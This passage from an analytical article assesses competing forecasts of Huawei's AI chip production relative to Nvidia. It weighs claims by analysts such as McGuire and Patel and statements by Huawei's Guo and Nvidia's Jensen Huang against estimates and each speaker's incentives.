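McGuire goes further and calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap. He wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That seems to depend on a very low starting point, such as the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Chinese chips in 2025. A hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for that year would probably put Huawei level with Nvidia, but an increase that large is out of reach from either starting point.

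Patel is the most prominent analyst who expects a rapid Chinese expansion. He says China gets less than 10 percent of new AI capacity today but could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, partly with foreign chips. He considers this equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips because Chinese chips are worse. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 50 gigawatts would be about 24 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei reaches in 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. Patel's figure therefore looks too high unless foreign chips make up much of it. He still expects China to be behind in 2029, and to catch up only if AI progress is slow. His company, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip industry, so it profits from interest in the subject but has no obvious stake in whether China catches up.

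Others claim only that the US lead is not safe. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told AP that nobody can be certain of holding an AI lead forever, and that Huawei's quick upgrade from the Atlas 950 to the Atlas 960 would make Washington more anxious. The warning is reasonable, but a product announcement is little evidence of how many chips Huawei can make.

Guo told the new employees that Huawei's goal in computing is "to become Nvidia", by making any large model run well on its hardware. He was stating an ambition to recruits, and Huawei has an interest in persuading customers that its chips have a future.

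Nvidia's statements are harder to interpret, because the company gains when Washington fears losing the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'*. He then posted a softer statement, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) noted that he had also described China as a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia.

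In May 2026, Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said the Chinese had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Huawei did gain customers in Nvidia's absence, but it reportedly cannot meet demand at home, which suggests that China does not have enough chips.
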